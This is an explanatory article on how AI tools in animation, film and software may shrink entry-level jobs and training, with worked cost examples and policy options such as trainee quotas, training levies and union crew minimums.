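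Studios used to train beginners cheaply because the beginners' work was useful in itself. Suppose a junior animator costs a studio $60,000 a year and produces routine drawings worth $60,000, so the studio trains the junior at no net cost. If AI can produce the same drawings for $10,000, hiring the junior costs the studio $50,000 a year more than using AI.

The investment might still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole. If the animator trains for a year, they might then be worth $100,000 more to later employers than those employers pay in wages. But studios now usually hire animators for one production at a time. If ten studios are equally likely to employ the animator next, the studio that paid for the training can expect only $10,000 of the benefit. Each studio therefore saves money by not hiring the beginner, even though the studios together would have gained $50,000 from the training.

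Software companies may face the same problem. According to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), large South Korean technology firms used to recruit graduates in annual groups but have mostly switched to hiring experienced people, though it is hard to prove that AI caused the change. Entry-level jobs made up only 4.4% of the country's IT vacancies in 2024.

In animation, beginners already pay for much of their training through college fees. They could also make themselves cheaper to hire by accepting lower wages while they learn. Both arrangements favour people with savings or family support. *Critical Crossroads* raised the same concern, because many people from poorer families had entered animation through junior jobs.

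Hollywood is unlikely to run short of experienced people soon, since the streaming bust left thousands of them looking for work. A shortage would appear only as they retire or leave the industry. If AI becomes able to do experienced artists' work too, the shortage might never appear, but there would be few jobs left to train for.

### Can beginners make their own films?

Optimists reply that AI helps beginners the most. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite several experiments, mostly in office work and programming, in which it did. If the same is true in film and animation, a studio could give a novice work that used to require a more experienced artist.

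Higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs, however. If each junior can clean up 60 drawings a day instead of 20, a studio that needs 600 a day can employ ten juniors instead of thirty. Juniors would have to take over other work to keep the remaining twenty jobs, and Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that firms adopting AI were giving juniors tasks from senior jobs. Meng and Chen cite a more hopeful example from software, a study in which firms that adopted Copilot, an AI programming assistant, hired more entry-level engineers.

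Beginners can also work without a studio. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026) write in *Dream Machine* that a teenager with an ordinary graphics card can now make images close in surface quality to a full studio's work in 2020. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses these tools, so his opinion is informed, but he offers no test of it. In China, a few amateurs have had enormous hits with AI micro-dramas.

Most films that beginners make alone will earn them little or nothing. If 1,000 beginners each made a film and were as successful as the makers of Chinese AI micro-dramas, only about 13 of the films would get enough views to break even. The other films might help their makers find work, but nobody would have paid them for their time. A beginner working alone also has no experienced colleague to point out mistakes.

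AI creates some paid jobs for beginners. Chinese studios hire "card pullers", and Luminate's report mentions "prompt animators", who direct AI models. But small productions that use AI may stop hiring beginners. The New Zealand film-maker Gwen Isaac, a member of the Massey research team, calls this "a double bind". AI helps her tiny, inexperienced crews finish their films, but each task she no longer contracts out could have been somebody's first job.

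### Tax credits, levies and union contracts

Governments that subsidise filming can require productions to train people in return. California's film tax credit has such a condition, but a production can easily meet it without giving anyone a job. Instead of taking on paid interns, it can host a workshop or a studio tour, or contribute money towards training.

A stricter rule could require one trainee for every $2 million of spending. A streaming service that spent $60 million would have to take on 30 trainees, whether it made five expensive episodes or twelve cheap ones. The number would not fall when AI reduced the labour needed for each title. The rule would also need to specify how many weeks each trainee is paid for, because a trainee on a shoot as short as that of *Moses* would otherwise have only a few days to learn.

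Levies deal more directly with studios' reluctance to train people who will leave. In Britain, makers of expensive television dramas contribute 0.5% of their British spending, up to a cap, to a training fund run by the industry body ScreenSkills. A company that trains nobody still pays towards the cost of training. But the fund can't create jobs, so if companies don't need beginners, many trainees will finish a course and find no vacancy.

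Union contracts can require companies to employ people. The Writers Guild's minimum size for writers' rooms does this, although it does not reserve places for beginners. The Animation Guild's report recommended minimum crew sizes and guaranteed weeks of work. The contract the guild's members approved in December 2024 requires studios to give notice and consult about some uses of AI. This may slow changes, but it does not require studios to hire juniors.

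Rules on minimum crew sizes would protect some junior jobs only if they also set a minimum number of beginners. They would also raise the cost of each title, so studios might make fewer titles or move more work abroad. These rules cover only unionised productions. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, just 12% of the artists belonged to a union, although 38% worked in an industry that had one.
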